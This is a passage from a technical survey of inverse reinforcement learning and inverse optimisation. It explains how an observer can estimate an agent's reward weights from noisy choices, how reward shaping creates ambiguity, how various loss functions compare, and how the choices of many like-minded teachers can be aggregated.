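The agent goes to the first place 55 per cent of the time, which implies a utility difference of 0.18. The observer then only has to solve a linear equation to find that w₁ − w₂ = 1.

With normal shocks, the second step of the two-step method becomes a probit instead of a logit, and the average shock of the chosen action has to be computed differently. With Gumbel shocks, that average is −κ log p for an action that the agent picks with probability p. There is usually no formula for normal shocks when the agent has more than two actions, so the observer has to invert the choice frequencies numerically and simulate the average shocks.

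The two-step method is less precise than maximum likelihood because errors in the estimated frequencies carry over to the weights. In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced these errors by using the estimated weights to update the choice probabilities, then estimating the weights again, and repeating both steps. If the estimates converge, they equal the nested fixed-point estimate from the same choice data.

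### Recovery with normal shocks

Wolpin and Keane (1994), in *The Solution and Estimation of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models by Simulation*, made models with many states practical by simulating the expected maximum in only some of the states and using a regression to fill in the rest. Their artificial data describe people who choose over their lives between working in either of two occupations, attending school, and staying at home. respy's *Keane and Wolpin (1994)*, a software guide that replicates the study, explains that experience pays off more in one occupation than in the other, so early choices affect later wages. Wolpin and Keane judged the approximation excellent, both in reproducing the exact solution and in the parameter estimates it produced. Britton and Waltmann (2021), in *Revisiting the solution of dynamic discrete choice models*, report that the method proved unreliable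 in some settings and develop an improved version.

O'Briant tested recovery directly with a simulated agent that moved around a 5 × 5 grid for ten steps at a time. β was 0.95, and each of the agent's five actions had an independent normal shock with σ = 1. The cells were divided into groups, and all cells in a group had the same reward. The table shows nested fixed-point estimates for a grid with five groups, averaged over 20 data sets, with standard deviations in brackets.

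| True reward | 100 choices | 500 choices | 1,000 choices |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.36 | 0.38 (0.36) | 0.30 (0.22) | 0.37 (0.10) |
| 0.36 | 0.43 (0.42) | 0.33 (0.16) | 0.38 (0.15) |
| 0.33 | 0.38 (0.17) | 0.34 (0.08) | 0.32 (0.06) |

The other two rewards were 1 and −1. O'Briant rescaled every estimate to run from −1 to 1, so those two were correct whenever the method identified the best and worst groups. Because of the rescaling, the experiment also doesn't test whether the method recovers the size of the rewards relative to the noise. The averages are close to the truth even with 100 choices, but a single data set of that size is not enough to estimate the middle rewards well. In a grid with true rewards of 1, 0.99, 0.94 and −1, 1,000 choices were too few to rank the first three reliably.

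O'Briant also adapted Abbeel and Ng's method, which matches feature expectations, to agents with normal shocks. The adapted method was slightly less accurate, but in one test it took 2 seconds instead of 55. O'Briant recommends it for problems with many parameters, although the results are evidence against this. With five groups and 1,000 choices, it took 386 seconds on average, while the nested fixed-point method took 66.

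O'Briant's "wind" model uses a different kind of noise. The agent makes a random move 30 per cent of the time, whatever it intended, and plans for this. One grid has prizes of 50 and 100 near cells with a penalty of 1,000. An agent with normal shocks collects the 50 on its way to the 100, while an agent in the wind gives up the 50 to stay clear of the penalty cells. If random moves are frequent enough, it gives up both prizes. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change what this agent does, so its behaviour cannot reveal their scale. O'Briant concludes that behaviour in the wind reveals at most the order of the rewards. That conclusion is too strong, because whether the agent risks going after the 50 depends on the size of that prize relative to the penalty.

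### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even unlimited data from one environment cannot identify an unrestricted reward function. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s)

The reward now adds the discounted h(s′) one period before the agent arrives in s′ and subtracts h(s′) when it arrives. Along any path, these terms cancel except for h at the starting state. Every action value in state s therefore falls by h(s), so the agent's choices stay the same. Computer scientists call this reward shaping. It leaves choices unchanged for any distribution of shocks, because subtracting a constant from all the action values lowers the expected maximum by that constant.

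With n states and m actions in each, there are nm rewards to find, but the choice frequencies provide only n(m − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers, one per state, correspond to the free choice of h.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from an extreme case of shaping, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its choice probability. Under Gumbel noise with scale 1, this reward explains the behaviour perfectly. It also makes the expected maximum utility zero in every state, so the future doesn't affect the agent's choices. The Gaussian equivalent is to invert the choice frequencies into utilities and shift them in each state until the expected maximum is zero. An agent that plans far ahead can therefore produce the same data as one that doesn't plan.

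This ambiguity does not matter to an observer who only wants to rank policies in the original environment. The 2025 paper proves that all these rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same.

Shaped rewards cause errors when the environment changes. In the first example of this section, B earns 1 today and leads to a state worth 2 tomorrow. Setting h = 2 for that state moves its reward to today, so that B earns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 immediately and nothing tomorrow. Under both reward functions, the agent is predicted to pick B 71 per cent of the time. If B no longer leads to the valuable state, its true value is 1 against 2 for A, and the agent picks it 24 per cent of the time. The prediction from the shaped rewards is still 71 per cent, because they still give B a value of 2.8.

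### Choosing between equivalent rewards

Requiring rewards to be a weighted sum of features often rules out shaping. In the example, B has the feature vector (0, 1) and the later state has (0, 2), so the later reward must be twice B's. The shaped rewards of 2.8 and 0 violate this. Shaping is possible only if the change it makes to the rewards is also a weighted sum of the features. A model with a separate feature for every combination of state and action rules out no shaping, so the restriction is justified only as far as the observer can justify the choice of features.

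Economists often use an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward the observer knows. Shaping must then leave those rewards unchanged, so h(s) must equal β times the average of h over the states the anchor action leads to. In a finite problem with β below 1, only h = 0 satisfies this everywhere. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, in which Lee and colleagues set the reward for quitting to zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the recovered rewards are wrong too, even when the model fits the choices perfectly.

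The 2025 paper allows the anchor to be any known weighted average of the rewards in each state. Its method, GenPQR, estimates the choice probabilities, solves one linear Bellman equation and then computes the rewards. An earlier method, DeepPQR, learns from the anchor action alone. In the paper's tests on 200 simulated trajectories in which the agent chose the anchor 16 per cent of the time, the mean squared error of the rewards was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and an anchor the agent chose more often, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. Both methods assume Gumbel shocks of known scale, and these tests used the correct anchor.

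Observing the agent in a second environment provides evidence where the observer would otherwise need an assumption. If the share of B falls from 71 to 24 per cent when it stops leading to the valuable state, the observer can reject the shaped rewards. Cao and colleagues proved, assuming perfect knowledge of the agent's behaviour, that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities differ sufficiently. Rawat and Rust note that with limited data, the error also depends on how different the two environments are.

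### Recent estimators

Most recent work aims to avoid repeatedly solving the Bellman equation or modeling the transitions. In 2025, Adusumilli and Eckardt combined the two-step method with temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning technique that estimates long-run totals from observed moves between states. Rawat and Rust report that Oğuz and Bray (2026) removed the inner loop by rewriting the Bellman equation, which made estimation up to a thousand times faster.

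Gumbel shocks remain the standard assumption because of the formulas they provide. The main alternative is Bayesian simulation, which draws the unseen shocks along with the parameters, much as Albert and Chib drew the unseen utilities. It allows normal shocks and shocks that persist over time, but takes more computation. Estimators that don't model the transitions still assume that the agent's beliefs about them are correct, so an agent that misjudges where its actions lead will appear to have different rewards from its true ones.

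Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the noise model with limits on how far each demonstrator's total reward can fall short of the best possible. The observer sets these limits and keeps every reward function that satisfies all of them. The paper gives cases in which this set comes arbitrarily close to the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, while a maximum-entropy estimate keeps a fixed error however good the data become. The guarantee holds only if the limits don't exclude the true reward, and the method produces a set of reward functions rather than one weight vector.

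## Choices from very large sets of options

A traveller crossing a 12 × 12 grid of junctions from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right and down, has 705,432 possible routes. No observer could estimate a separate choice probability for each route, and the GHK simulator would need a draw for almost every rejected one. Delivery schedules and investment portfolios present the same problem. But the observer usually has a solver, a program that finds the best option for any given weights without listing the others, and inverse optimisation uses it.

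The agent's forward problem is

maximise w · x over all x in X

For a route, x has one entry per road, which is 1 if the route uses the road and 0 if it doesn't. Each entry of w is the negative of a road's cost, and X is the set of vectors that describe a connected route from start to finish. If every road's cost is a weighted sum of features such as distance and steepness, the observer can estimate those few shared weights instead of one cost per road.

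### Noise in the objective and noise in the record

Noise can enter this problem in two places, one of which is the agent's objective. An agent with this weight noise solves the forward problem for w + η instead of w, so routes that share many roads have strongly correlated utilities. The observed decision is always a real route, and it is the best one for the agent's weights at that moment.

When the noise is in the record, the agent chooses the best option for w, but the observer sees that choice with an error added. A choice of A = (1, 0) might appear as (1.3, −0.2), which is not on the menu. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) treats all noise, including the agent's own mistakes, as an error with mean zero added to the best option.

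The two kinds of noise lead to different average decisions. Suppose an agent with weights (2, 1) repeatedly chooses between A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). With noise in the record, the average recorded decision is (1, 0), which is the best option. With noise in the objective of variance 1 per weight, the average is (0.760, 0.240), which is not one of the options. A method designed for noise in the record can therefore fail when the noise is in the objective, however many choices the observer collects.

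### Three ways to measure a bad fit

Most methods choose the weights that minimise an average loss, a number that measures how badly candidate weights explain a decision.

Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd proposed in 2011 to measure how far a decision violates the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. At an optimal choice, every change that would raise utility is blocked by some constraint. The conditions give each constraint a multiplier of at least zero, which can be positive only if the choice is exactly at that constraint's limit. Together, the multipliers must balance the weights' effect on utility. Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, its utility is that number times a positive weight w, and the recorded choice is 0.9. The upper limit needs a multiplier of w to balance the weight, but the choice is 0.1 below that limit, so the loss, which measures the violation, is 0.1w. A smaller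 weight therefore always fits better, and w = 0 fits perfectly.

The suboptimality loss, which Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues introduced, is the utility that the agent gave up according to the candidate weights:

max over x in X of w · x, minus w · y

Here y is the observed decision. If the agent picks A with frequency p and B otherwise, the average loss is (1 − p)(w₁ − w₂) when w₁ is larger and p(w₂ − w₁) when w₂ is larger. If the agent sometimes picks each option, the loss is positive unless w₁ = w₂, so it reaches its minimum of zero at every tie, including w = 0. The true weights (2, 1) have a loss of 0.24. If we add the menu of (1, 1) against (0, 0), from which the agent picks (0, 0) 1.7 per cent of the time, only w = 0 has zero loss.

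Excluding zero does not solve the problem. If the observer requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to 3, the combined loss on the two menus is smallest at (1.5, 1.5), although the true first weight is twice the second.

Aswani and colleagues define the loss as the squared distance between the observed decision and the nearest decision that is optimal under the candidate weights. For A and B, any weights with w₁ > w₂ make A optimal, so each pick of B has a loss of 2 and the average loss is 0.48. Weights that favour B have an average loss of 1.52. Ties are again a problem, because both options are optimal when w₁ = w₂ and the loss is always zero. Aswani and colleagues rule out ties by assuming that every candidate weight vector gives a unique solution with probability 1.

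### Consistency and its computing cost

Under that assumption, Aswani and colleagues proved that minimising the squared distance is consistent, meaning the estimate converges to the true weights as the data grow. The proof also requires a bounded set of candidate weights, circumstances varied enough to separate any two of them, and recording errors that have mean zero and do not depend on the circumstances. They also proved that the KKT method and a related method based on variational inequalities are inconsistent under the same kind of noise. Those methods measure lost utility and violated constraints, while the noise acts on the decision.

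The proof doesn't cover noise in the objective, and the result can fail when there is such noise. Suppose an agent with weights (3, 1) and unit weight noise chooses among A, B and the second bus, D = (0.99, 0.02). Its best option is A, but its average pick is about (0.92, 0.08), which is closer to D than to A. The squared distance is therefore smallest for weights that make D the best option. Those weights have a ratio w₁/w₂ between 0.99 and 2, but the true ratio is 3.

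Minimising the squared distance is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Aswani and colleagues offer two methods for handling this difficulty. One lays a grid over the possible weights and solves a convex problem at each point. With 20 values per weight, five weights require 3.2 million problems and ten require about 10 trillion. The authors recommend the method for at most four or five parameters. That is enough for some applications, such as using a household's thermostat settings to infer its preferred temperature and its willingness to pay for comfort.

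The other, semiparametric method averages the decisions made in similar circumstances to remove the noise, then finds weights that make the averages nearly optimal. Its computing time grows only polynomially with the number of weights, but it needs far more data. Even with a single variable describing the circumstances, the proven bound on the error of the averages shrinks as n^(−1/18), where n is the number of observations, so halving the bound takes about 262,000 times as many observations. The actual error may shrink faster. The method also relies on the errors cancelling when averaged, but noise in the objective does not cancel.

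### Averaging the solutions of perturbed problems

Berthet and colleagues put the noise in the objective from the start. Given current weights w and a noise level σ, their method works as follows:

1. Draw a vector Z of independent standard normal numbers and run the solver with the weights w + σZ.
2. Repeat this for several draws and average the solutions. The result is the average decision that the current weights predict.
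3. Subtract the predicted average from the observed one, and move the weights a small step in the direction of the difference.
4. Continue until the two averages match.

An agent with weights (2, 1) and unit weight noise, choosing from the menu of A, B and (0, 0), has an average pick of (0.758, 0.238). If the search starts at w = (0, 0), the perturbed agent picks A and B with probability 3/8 each, so the predicted average is (0.375, 0.375). The observed average minus the predicted one is (0.383, −0.137), so the first step raises w₁ and lowers w₂. The search later has to raise w₂ again, because only (2, 1) reproduces the observed average.

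These steps minimise a Fenchel–Young loss, one of a family of losses that machine learning researchers developed for predicting structured objects such as rankings. Apart from a term that does not depend on w, the loss is

L(w) = E[ max over x in X of (w + σZ) · x ] − w · y

The first term of L, the expected maximum, is convex because it averages the largest of several linear functions of w. Subtracting the linear term w · y preserves convexity, so every local minimum of L is a global minimum. The gradient of the expected maximum is the predicted average decision, so the gradient of L is the predicted average minus the observed decision. If the observer uses the agent's true noise distribution, the expected gradient is zero at the true weights. If the menus also identify the weights, the true weights are the only minimum of the expected value of L, which makes the estimate consistent.

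Setting σ to zero turns L into the suboptimality loss. With noise, w = 0 no longer fits perfectly, because the expected maximum is positive there. For repeated choices between A and B with unit weight noise, L is 0.56 at zero weights or any other tie and 0.44 at the true weights, (2, 1). The suboptimality loss is instead lower at the ties, where it is 0, than at the true weights, where it is 0.24. Doubling the assumed σ doubles the estimated weights.

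The method treats the solver as a black box and works with very few draws. In one experiment, Berthet and colleagues trained a neural network on 10,000 images of 12 × 12 terrain maps, each paired with its lowest-cost route, using a single draw per image at each step. The network accurately predicted the lowest-cost routes on new maps. They also tested the loss on 21 label-ranking data sets. On at least three-quarters of these, it performed better than the alternatives or within 5 per cent of them. Both experiments evaluated predictions and did not test how well the method recovers weights.

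Noise on every road adds up along a route, so the cost of a route with 100 roads has ten times the standard deviation of the cost of a single road. In *Inverse Optimization Latent Variable Models for Learning Costs Applied to Route Problems*, Lahoud, Schaffernicht and Stork (2025) prove that all routes have equally noisy costs if they have the same number of roads, and treat this as a reasonable approximation for real ship and taxi journeys. Their model also lets costs differ between travellers.

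### Comparison with maximum likelihood

For a menu of two, let d be the feature difference and τ the standard deviation of the difference in noise, so that the agent picks the first option with probability Φ(s), where s = w · d/τ. Write y = 1 if the agent picks the first option and y = 0 if not. One choice then moves the weights in proportion to

Fenchel–Young: (y − Φ(s)) d

probit likelihood: (y − Φ(s)) d × φ(s)/(τ Φ(s)Φ(−s))

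Maximum likelihood and the Fenchel–Young loss both use the residual y − Φ(s), which averages zero at the true reward weights if the noise model is right, so both methods are consistent. Only maximum likelihood multiplies each residual by a factor that reflects how much information it carries. Under the logit model with a fixed scale, this factor is constant and the two methods coincide.

Estimates from the Fenchel–Young loss can be almost as precise as those from maximum likelihood. Suppose the agent has option noise with σ = 1 and the observer sees 100 choices from each of three menus: A against B, (1, 1) against (0, 0), and (1, 0) against (0, 0). The estimate of the second weight has a standard error of 0.214 with the Fenchel–Young loss and 0.212 with maximum likelihood.

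Under weight noise, the Fenchel–Young estimate has more extra variance relative to maximum likelihood when menus differ in scale. Suppose half the choices are between (1, 0) and (0, 1) and half are between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Both menus give the same choice probabilities and equally precise evidence about w₁ − w₂, but the Fenchel–Young loss counts residuals from the larger-scale menu ten times as heavily. This makes the variance of the estimate 67 per cent higher than with maximum likelihood. Rescaling the menus to a common scale would remove this extra variance.

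With hundreds of thousands of routes, the likelihood is impractical to compute because it requires the probability of the exact route the agent took. Minimizing the Fenchel–Young loss requires only the average route, which the solver can estimate. This is a case of McFadden's method of simulated moments, with the options' features as the multipliers, so a few draws per choice are enough. Berthet and colleagues give a formula for the estimate's covariance in large samples, which an observer can use to compute standard errors.

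### Tests with noise in the objective

Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, use the same kind of loss but replace the Gaussian draws with a quadratic penalty. Their predicted decision maximises

w · x − (λ/2)‖x‖²

over a convex set, which lets it be a blend of several options. The gradient is again the predicted decision minus the observed one, and the observer solves only one problem per observation at each step.

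The penalty implies a different choice curve from the probit. For A and B, the predicted share of A is ½ + (w₁ − w₂)/(2λ), bounded by 0 and 1. Noise differences spread evenly between −λ and λ would give the same line. If the observer fits this model to the shares of 76.0 per cent for A over B and 98.3 per cent for (1, 1) over (0, 0), the estimated weight ratio is 1.72 for any λ, instead of 2.

In their main theory, Li and colleagues assume that the noise is in the recorded decisions. They bound the decision error, which is the average squared distance between the best decisions under the estimated weights and those under the true weights. One part of the bound comes from the penalty and vanishes as λ shrinks, while the other comes from limited data and is multiplied by 4/λ. The result also requires that the penalised model can reproduce the average decision in every circumstance, which they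 concede could be a strong assumption.

In an appendix, they test the method with noise in the objective. On each occasion, the agent minimises (w + u + η) · x, where w is the vector of ten weights, u is a known vector that changes each time, and η is standard normal noise. All ten weights are 0.5 in the two problems below. Because the observer knows u, the size of u fixes the scale of the weights. In the budget problem, the agent can buy up to 3 units in total, so it buys 3 units of the item with the lowest entry in w + u + η if that entry is negative, and otherwise buys nothing. In the box problem, it sets each entry of x to −1 if the corresponding entry of w + u + η is positive and to 1 if it is negative.

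The table gives averages over 100 repetitions with λ = 0.1. Parameter error is the sum of the absolute errors in the ten weights, shown first for 50 observations and then for 1,000. Decision error and regret are for 1,000 observations, where regret is the utility lost by following the estimated weights. The optimality-margin method, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2023, searches for weights that satisfy the optimality conditions of a linear program by a margin.

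| Method | Budget: parameter error | Decision error | Regret | Box: parameter error | Decision error | Regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fenchel–Young, quadratic | 1.15 → 0.22 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 1.83 → 1.69 | 3.39 | 0.15 |
| Semiparametric | 1.84 → 1.48 | 1.71 | 0.03 | 2.10 → 2.08 | 4.20 | 0.23 |
| KKT violation | 2.17 → 3.50 | 5.46 | 0.33 | 3.85 → 4.93 | 9.86 | 1.22 |
| Variational inequality (suboptimality) | 2.09 → 1.81 | 1.61 | 0.02 | 2.09 → 2.01 | 4.04 | 0.21 |
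| Optimality margin | 5.91 → 5.82 | 2.38 | 0.04 | 2.57 → 2.46 | 4.93 | 0.31 |

The Fenchel–Young method had the lowest errors in both problems. In the box problem, however, its parameter error was 1.67 with 100 observations and 1.69 with 1,000, so it had stopped improving.

The mismatch between the penalty and the noise causes these errors. Each entry of u is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so without noise a weight of 0.5 would make the cost positive 75 per cent of the time. Gaussian noise reduces this to 66.6 per cent. The quadratic model has no Gaussian noise, so it matches this lower share at a smaller weight, 0.33. Ten errors of 0.17 add up to the 1.7 in the table. The same shift implies a decision error of 3.37, almost exactly the reported figure. Averaging over Gaussian draws of the right size would instead match the observed share at a weight of 0.5.

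The low parameter error in the budget problem is harder to explain. At the true weights, the noisy agent buys 2.95 units on average, but the quadratic model predicts about 2.6, so the loss is not smallest at those weights. The low error may depend on where the gradient search started or stopped.

In a third problem, the known vector multiplies the weights instead of being added to them. The semiparametric, KKT and suboptimality methods all had a parameter error of 5.50, the same error as an estimate of zero. The Fenchel–Young estimate had an error of 2.80 but always led to the right decision, because the decision depends only on the signs of the weights. Li and colleagues say that the sizes of these weights cannot be identified, which is true when decisions are noise-free. But if the objective had Gaussian noise of known size, the choice frequencies would identify them.

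The two remaining problems are nonlinear. As the amount of data increased, the Fenchel–Young parameter error levelled off at 1.28 with a quadratic objective and at about 0.50 with a spherical constraint. Both errors were lower than those of any competing method that produced a result.

The method is usually much faster than the others. In the box problem with noise in the record, 100 runs with 1,000 observations each took 3 seconds, compared with 54 for the suboptimality method and about 3,200 for the semiparametric one.

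Li and colleagues also used Uber data on travel times between 45 districts of Los Angeles. For each period, they computed the fastest route across the city from the measured times and treated it as the agent's choice. The task was to predict travel times on 93 road links from the weather and the calendar, given only the chosen routes. The measured times differ from any such prediction, so the objective contains noise with a natural distribution. With two years of data, the predicted routes took 0.84 per cent longer than the fastest ones, compared with 3.26 per cent for the optimality-margin method and over 12 per cent for the other methods. The test can't measure how well a method recovers the true weights, because none exist here.

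### Guarantees for agents with little or no noise

Much stronger guarantees are available if the agent never makes a mistake. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, consider an observer who chooses any weights that explain all T observed decisions, using a convex rule that always gives a unique answer. With probability at least 1 − β, the share of new situations in which the agent's decision is not optimal under those weights is at most

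(2/T)(d + log(1/β))

where d is the number of weights. With ten weights and 1,000 observations, the share is at most 2.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, however many options the agent has. Halving the bound takes twice as many observations.

The bound is not very informative when the agent's decision is only one of many that are optimal under the estimated weights. Fatemi and colleagues obtain the same rate for predicting the exact decision by choosing weights far from any that produce ties, and prove that no method of this kind can improve on it. But a single noisy choice can leave no non-zero weights that explain all the data, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an agent with Gaussian noise.

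Other guarantees allow for mistakes by the agent. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer that predicts each decision before seeing it and then updates its estimate of the weights. Regret is the total utility, under the true weights, that the agent's decisions earn beyond the predicted ones. For an agent that always chooses the best option, the paper's method keeps regret over T decisions within a constant multiple of n ln T, where n is the number of weights, and no method can guarantee less than a constant multiple of n. If the agent's mistakes reduce its total utility by Δ, the bound gains a term proportional to √(Δ n ln T).

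An agent with Gaussian noise keeps making mistakes, so Δ grows in proportion to T. In repeated choices between A and B, Δ is 0.24T because the agent loses 1 unit of utility in 24 per cent of choices. The regret per choice still shrinks to zero or below, but Sakaue and colleagues measure it against the agent's actual choices. An observer can therefore satisfy the bound with predictions that are no better on average than those choices, even though always predicting A would yield 0.24 more utility per choice.

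### Decisions that fall short in every respect

In *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, Kitaoka (2026) looks for weights whose best option is at least as good as the agent's decision in every component, rather than trying to reproduce imperfect decisions. The loss is the highest utility available in X minus the highest utility among options that match or beat the observed decision in every component. The method needs only a solver, so it also works when some quantities must be whole numbers.

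In one test, simulated agents packed a knapsack with the best combination of items and then lost one unit of each item with probability 0.2. Kitaoka compared the new loss with the suboptimality loss, using the same gradient method and number of solver calls. With 20 kinds of item, the new loss led to weights that matched or beat every observed decision in 98 per cent of trials, compared with 16 per cent for the suboptimality loss. With 100 kinds, the figures were 76 and 0 per cent. Across five tasks and three optimisation methods, the new loss did better more often than it did worse in 14 of 15 comparisons.

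The knapsack test suits the method because the errors only remove items, so weights that beat every decision are certain to exist. Gaussian noise in the utilities instead makes the agent trade one feature for another. When the agent picks option B over option A, it gets more of the second feature and less of the first, and no available option has more of both features than B.

Finding weights with zero loss also doesn't mean that the observer has recovered the agent's weights. Kitaoka proves that equal weights have zero loss for a class of discrete problems, whatever the agent does. The choice between A and B is in this class, since both options are optimal at equal weights.

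## Many agents whose weights scatter around a common vector

Suppose each of many agents has its own weights, wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ. The vector w* is common to the group, and each entry of ηᵢ is an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ. Every agent picks the best option under its own weights. The observer wants to find w*, or at least the option that is best under w*. If each agent chooses once, the choices have the same distribution as repeated choices by a single agent with weight noise, so the earlier formulas still apply. The model assumes the weights have a single centre, so if the group has two opposed camps, w* might not be close to any agent's weights.

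Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia study this problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (2021), with the aim of eventually aligning AI systems with a society's values. They justify the common vector with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. Speakers of a language share a grammar but make errors when they talk, and people may likewise share moral rules that they apply imperfectly.

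### Why the most common choice can be wrong

With two options, the majority is right if the group is large enough. By the weight-noise formula, the share of agents who pick A over B is

Φ( w* · (x_A − x_B) / (σ‖x_A − x_B‖) )

which is above one half exactly when A is better under w*. In the running example, with w* = (2, 1) and σ = 1, A again gets 76 per cent. With w* = (1.1, 1), it gets only 52.8 per cent, and the group needs about 850 members for its majority to be right 95 per cent of the time.

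With three options, the best one under w* can be the least popular. Noothigattu and colleagues use a menu with a balanced option, (1, 1), and two lopsided ones, (2, −δ) and (−δ, 2), with δ > 0. If w* = (1, 1), the balanced option is worth 2 and the lopsided ones are worth 2 − δ each. But an agent picks the balanced option only if both its weights are positive and neither is more than 1 + δ times the other. With δ = 0.5 and σ = 1, 22.4 per cent of agents pick the balanced option and 38.8 per cent pick each lopsided one.

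The balanced option would still win 61 per cent of the vote against either of the other options alone. In a large group, majority votes between pairs of options always match the ranking under w*, because the two-option formula applies to every pair. When agents name only their favourite, the balanced option loses some agents to one lopsided option and some to the other.

### Copying the average teacher

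In a sequential problem, each agent is a teacher that follows the best policy for its own weights, and the observer sees a stretch of its behaviour. Noothigattu and colleagues compare the observer's policy with the "uniform mixture", which picks one teacher at random and copies it throughout, so its expected reward is the teachers' average.

An observer can do about as well by matching the teachers' average feature totals, since reward is linear in the features. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning both do this. Suppose there are d features with values between −1 and 1, w* has a length of at most 1, and the observer's policy matches the observed totals to within ε/3. Its reward under w* is then within ε of the average teacher's, with probability at least 1 − q, if the number of teachers is at least

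72 d ln(2/q) / (ε²(1 − β)²)

and the observer watches each one for at least ln(3√d/((1 − β)ε))/ln(1/β) steps, where β is the discount factor. With three features, β = 0.95, ε = 1 and 95 per cent confidence, this means about 319,000 teachers and 91 steps each. The requirement is very cautious. In the simulations by Noothigattu and colleagues, 50 teachers and 30 steps were enough for a close match.

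The average teacher itself falls short of the best policy π*, because each teacher's noise favours the policy it chose. Write μ(π) for the feature expectations of a policy π. Teacher i values its own policy πᵢ at least as highly as π*, so (w* + ηᵢ) · μ(πᵢ) ≥ (w* + ηᵢ) · μ(π*). Rearranging gives

w* · μ(π*) − w* · μ(πᵢ) ≤ ηᵢ · (μ(πᵢ) − μ(π*))

The left side is the reward that the teacher loses under w*. On the right, the noise vector has an average length of at most σ√d. The difference in feature expectations has a length of at most 2√d/(1 − β), since every entry of μ is between −1/(1 − β) and 1/(1 − β). The average loss is therefore at most 2dσ/(1 − β), which Noothigattu and colleagues write as O(dσ). Adding more teachers doesn't reduce it, because the new teachers are just as noisy.

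They also give an example meant to show that a loss proportional to dσ can occur. One action is worth dσ/2 under w*. The other actions are worth nothing, but they include every combination of the remaining d − 1 features. Among these, a teacher prefers the combination of exactly those features that its noise makes attractive, which it values at about 0.4dσ on average. With many features, that value almost never exceeds dσ/2, so nearly every teacher picks the best action and the example fails. Lowering the value of the best action to dσ/4 fixes the example, because nearly every teacher then picks a worthless combination.

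Noothigattu and colleagues simulated two tasks on a 10 × 10 grid. In one, an agent fetches a bottle of milk, soothing crying babies on the way and trying not to disturb the quiet ones. In the other, a boat sails between squares that each have ten random features. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm earned almost exactly as much as the average teacher in both. As σ rose from 0.5 to 1, the average teacher's reward fell from 3.93 to 0.39 in the milk task and from 14.27 to 9.84 in the sailing task. With very large noise, the sailing teachers did about as well as an agent that moved at random.

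### Recovering the best option from a single menu

An observer who estimates w* can do better than the average teacher. Noothigattu and colleagues show how for problems with one state, which they call the inverse multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that give such problems their name. Let pₖ be the share of agents who pick option k, and Pₖ(w) the share that the model predicts for candidate weights w. Their method minimises the cross-entropy

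−Σ pₖ log Pₖ(w)

This is the negative log-likelihood per agent, so the method is maximum likelihood. The model is a special case of Hausman and Wise's random-coefficient probit, with no option noise and with independent weights of equal variance. An observer who doesn't know σ can set it to 1.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the cross-entropy is convex under a rank condition. For each option, the differences between its features and those of the m − 1 others must be linearly independent. This requires at least m − 1 features, which excludes, for example, a menu of four options with two features. Their proof uses this condition to ensure that the noise in those differences has a Gaussian density. That density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave, and so is the distribution function that gives Pₖ(w).

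The rank condition is unnecessary. Let Cₖ be the cone of weights that make option k best, and let g be the density of the noise. Then

Pₖ(w) = ∫ g(v − w) dv, over all v in Cₖ

Because Cₖ is convex and g is Gaussian, the integrand, set to zero outside Cₖ, is log-concave in v and w together. Integrating a log-concave function over some of its variables gives a log-concave function of the others, by Prékopa's theorem. Each log Pₖ(w) is therefore concave however many options there are, and the cross-entropy is convex. An option whose cone has no interior doesn't affect this result, since agents pick it with probability zero.

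The paper's formula for the gradient does need the rank condition, but a simpler one does not:

∇ log Pₖ(w) = (v̄ₖ − w)/σ²

Here v̄ₖ is the average of the noisy weight vectors that fall in Cₖ. The observer can estimate it by drawing weights around w and averaging those that make option k best. At the minimum of the cross-entropy, w equals the average of the v̄ₖ, weighted by the observed shares.

In the menu with δ = 0.5, the balanced option is the best under w* even though only 22.4 per cent of agents pick it. If the agents' weights were centred on zero, its share would be only 6.3 per cent, because its cone covers 22.6 of the 360 degrees. The higher observed share is evidence that the average agent likes both features. The equal shares of the lopsided options show that the average agent likes both features equally, so w* must lie in the middle of the balanced option's cone.

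On randomly generated menus, the most common choice is very likely to be the best option anyway. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore tested their method on the balanced and lopsided options, with w* = (1, 1), 500 agents and 1,000 runs per setting. With σ = 1, they varied δ from 0.01 to 3. The most common choice was almost always wrong when δ was well below 1 and almost always right when δ was well above 1. The estimated weights identified the best option in every run once δ was slightly above zero. The table gives calculated shares for this design, with a large-sample approximation of the method's success rate.

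| δ | Agents who pick the best option | Agents who pick each other option | Success rate of estimated weights |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 47.3% | about 76% |
| 0.2 | 10.4% | 44.8% | about 98% |
| 0.5 | 22.4% | 38.8% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 48.7% | 25.7% | over 99.9% |

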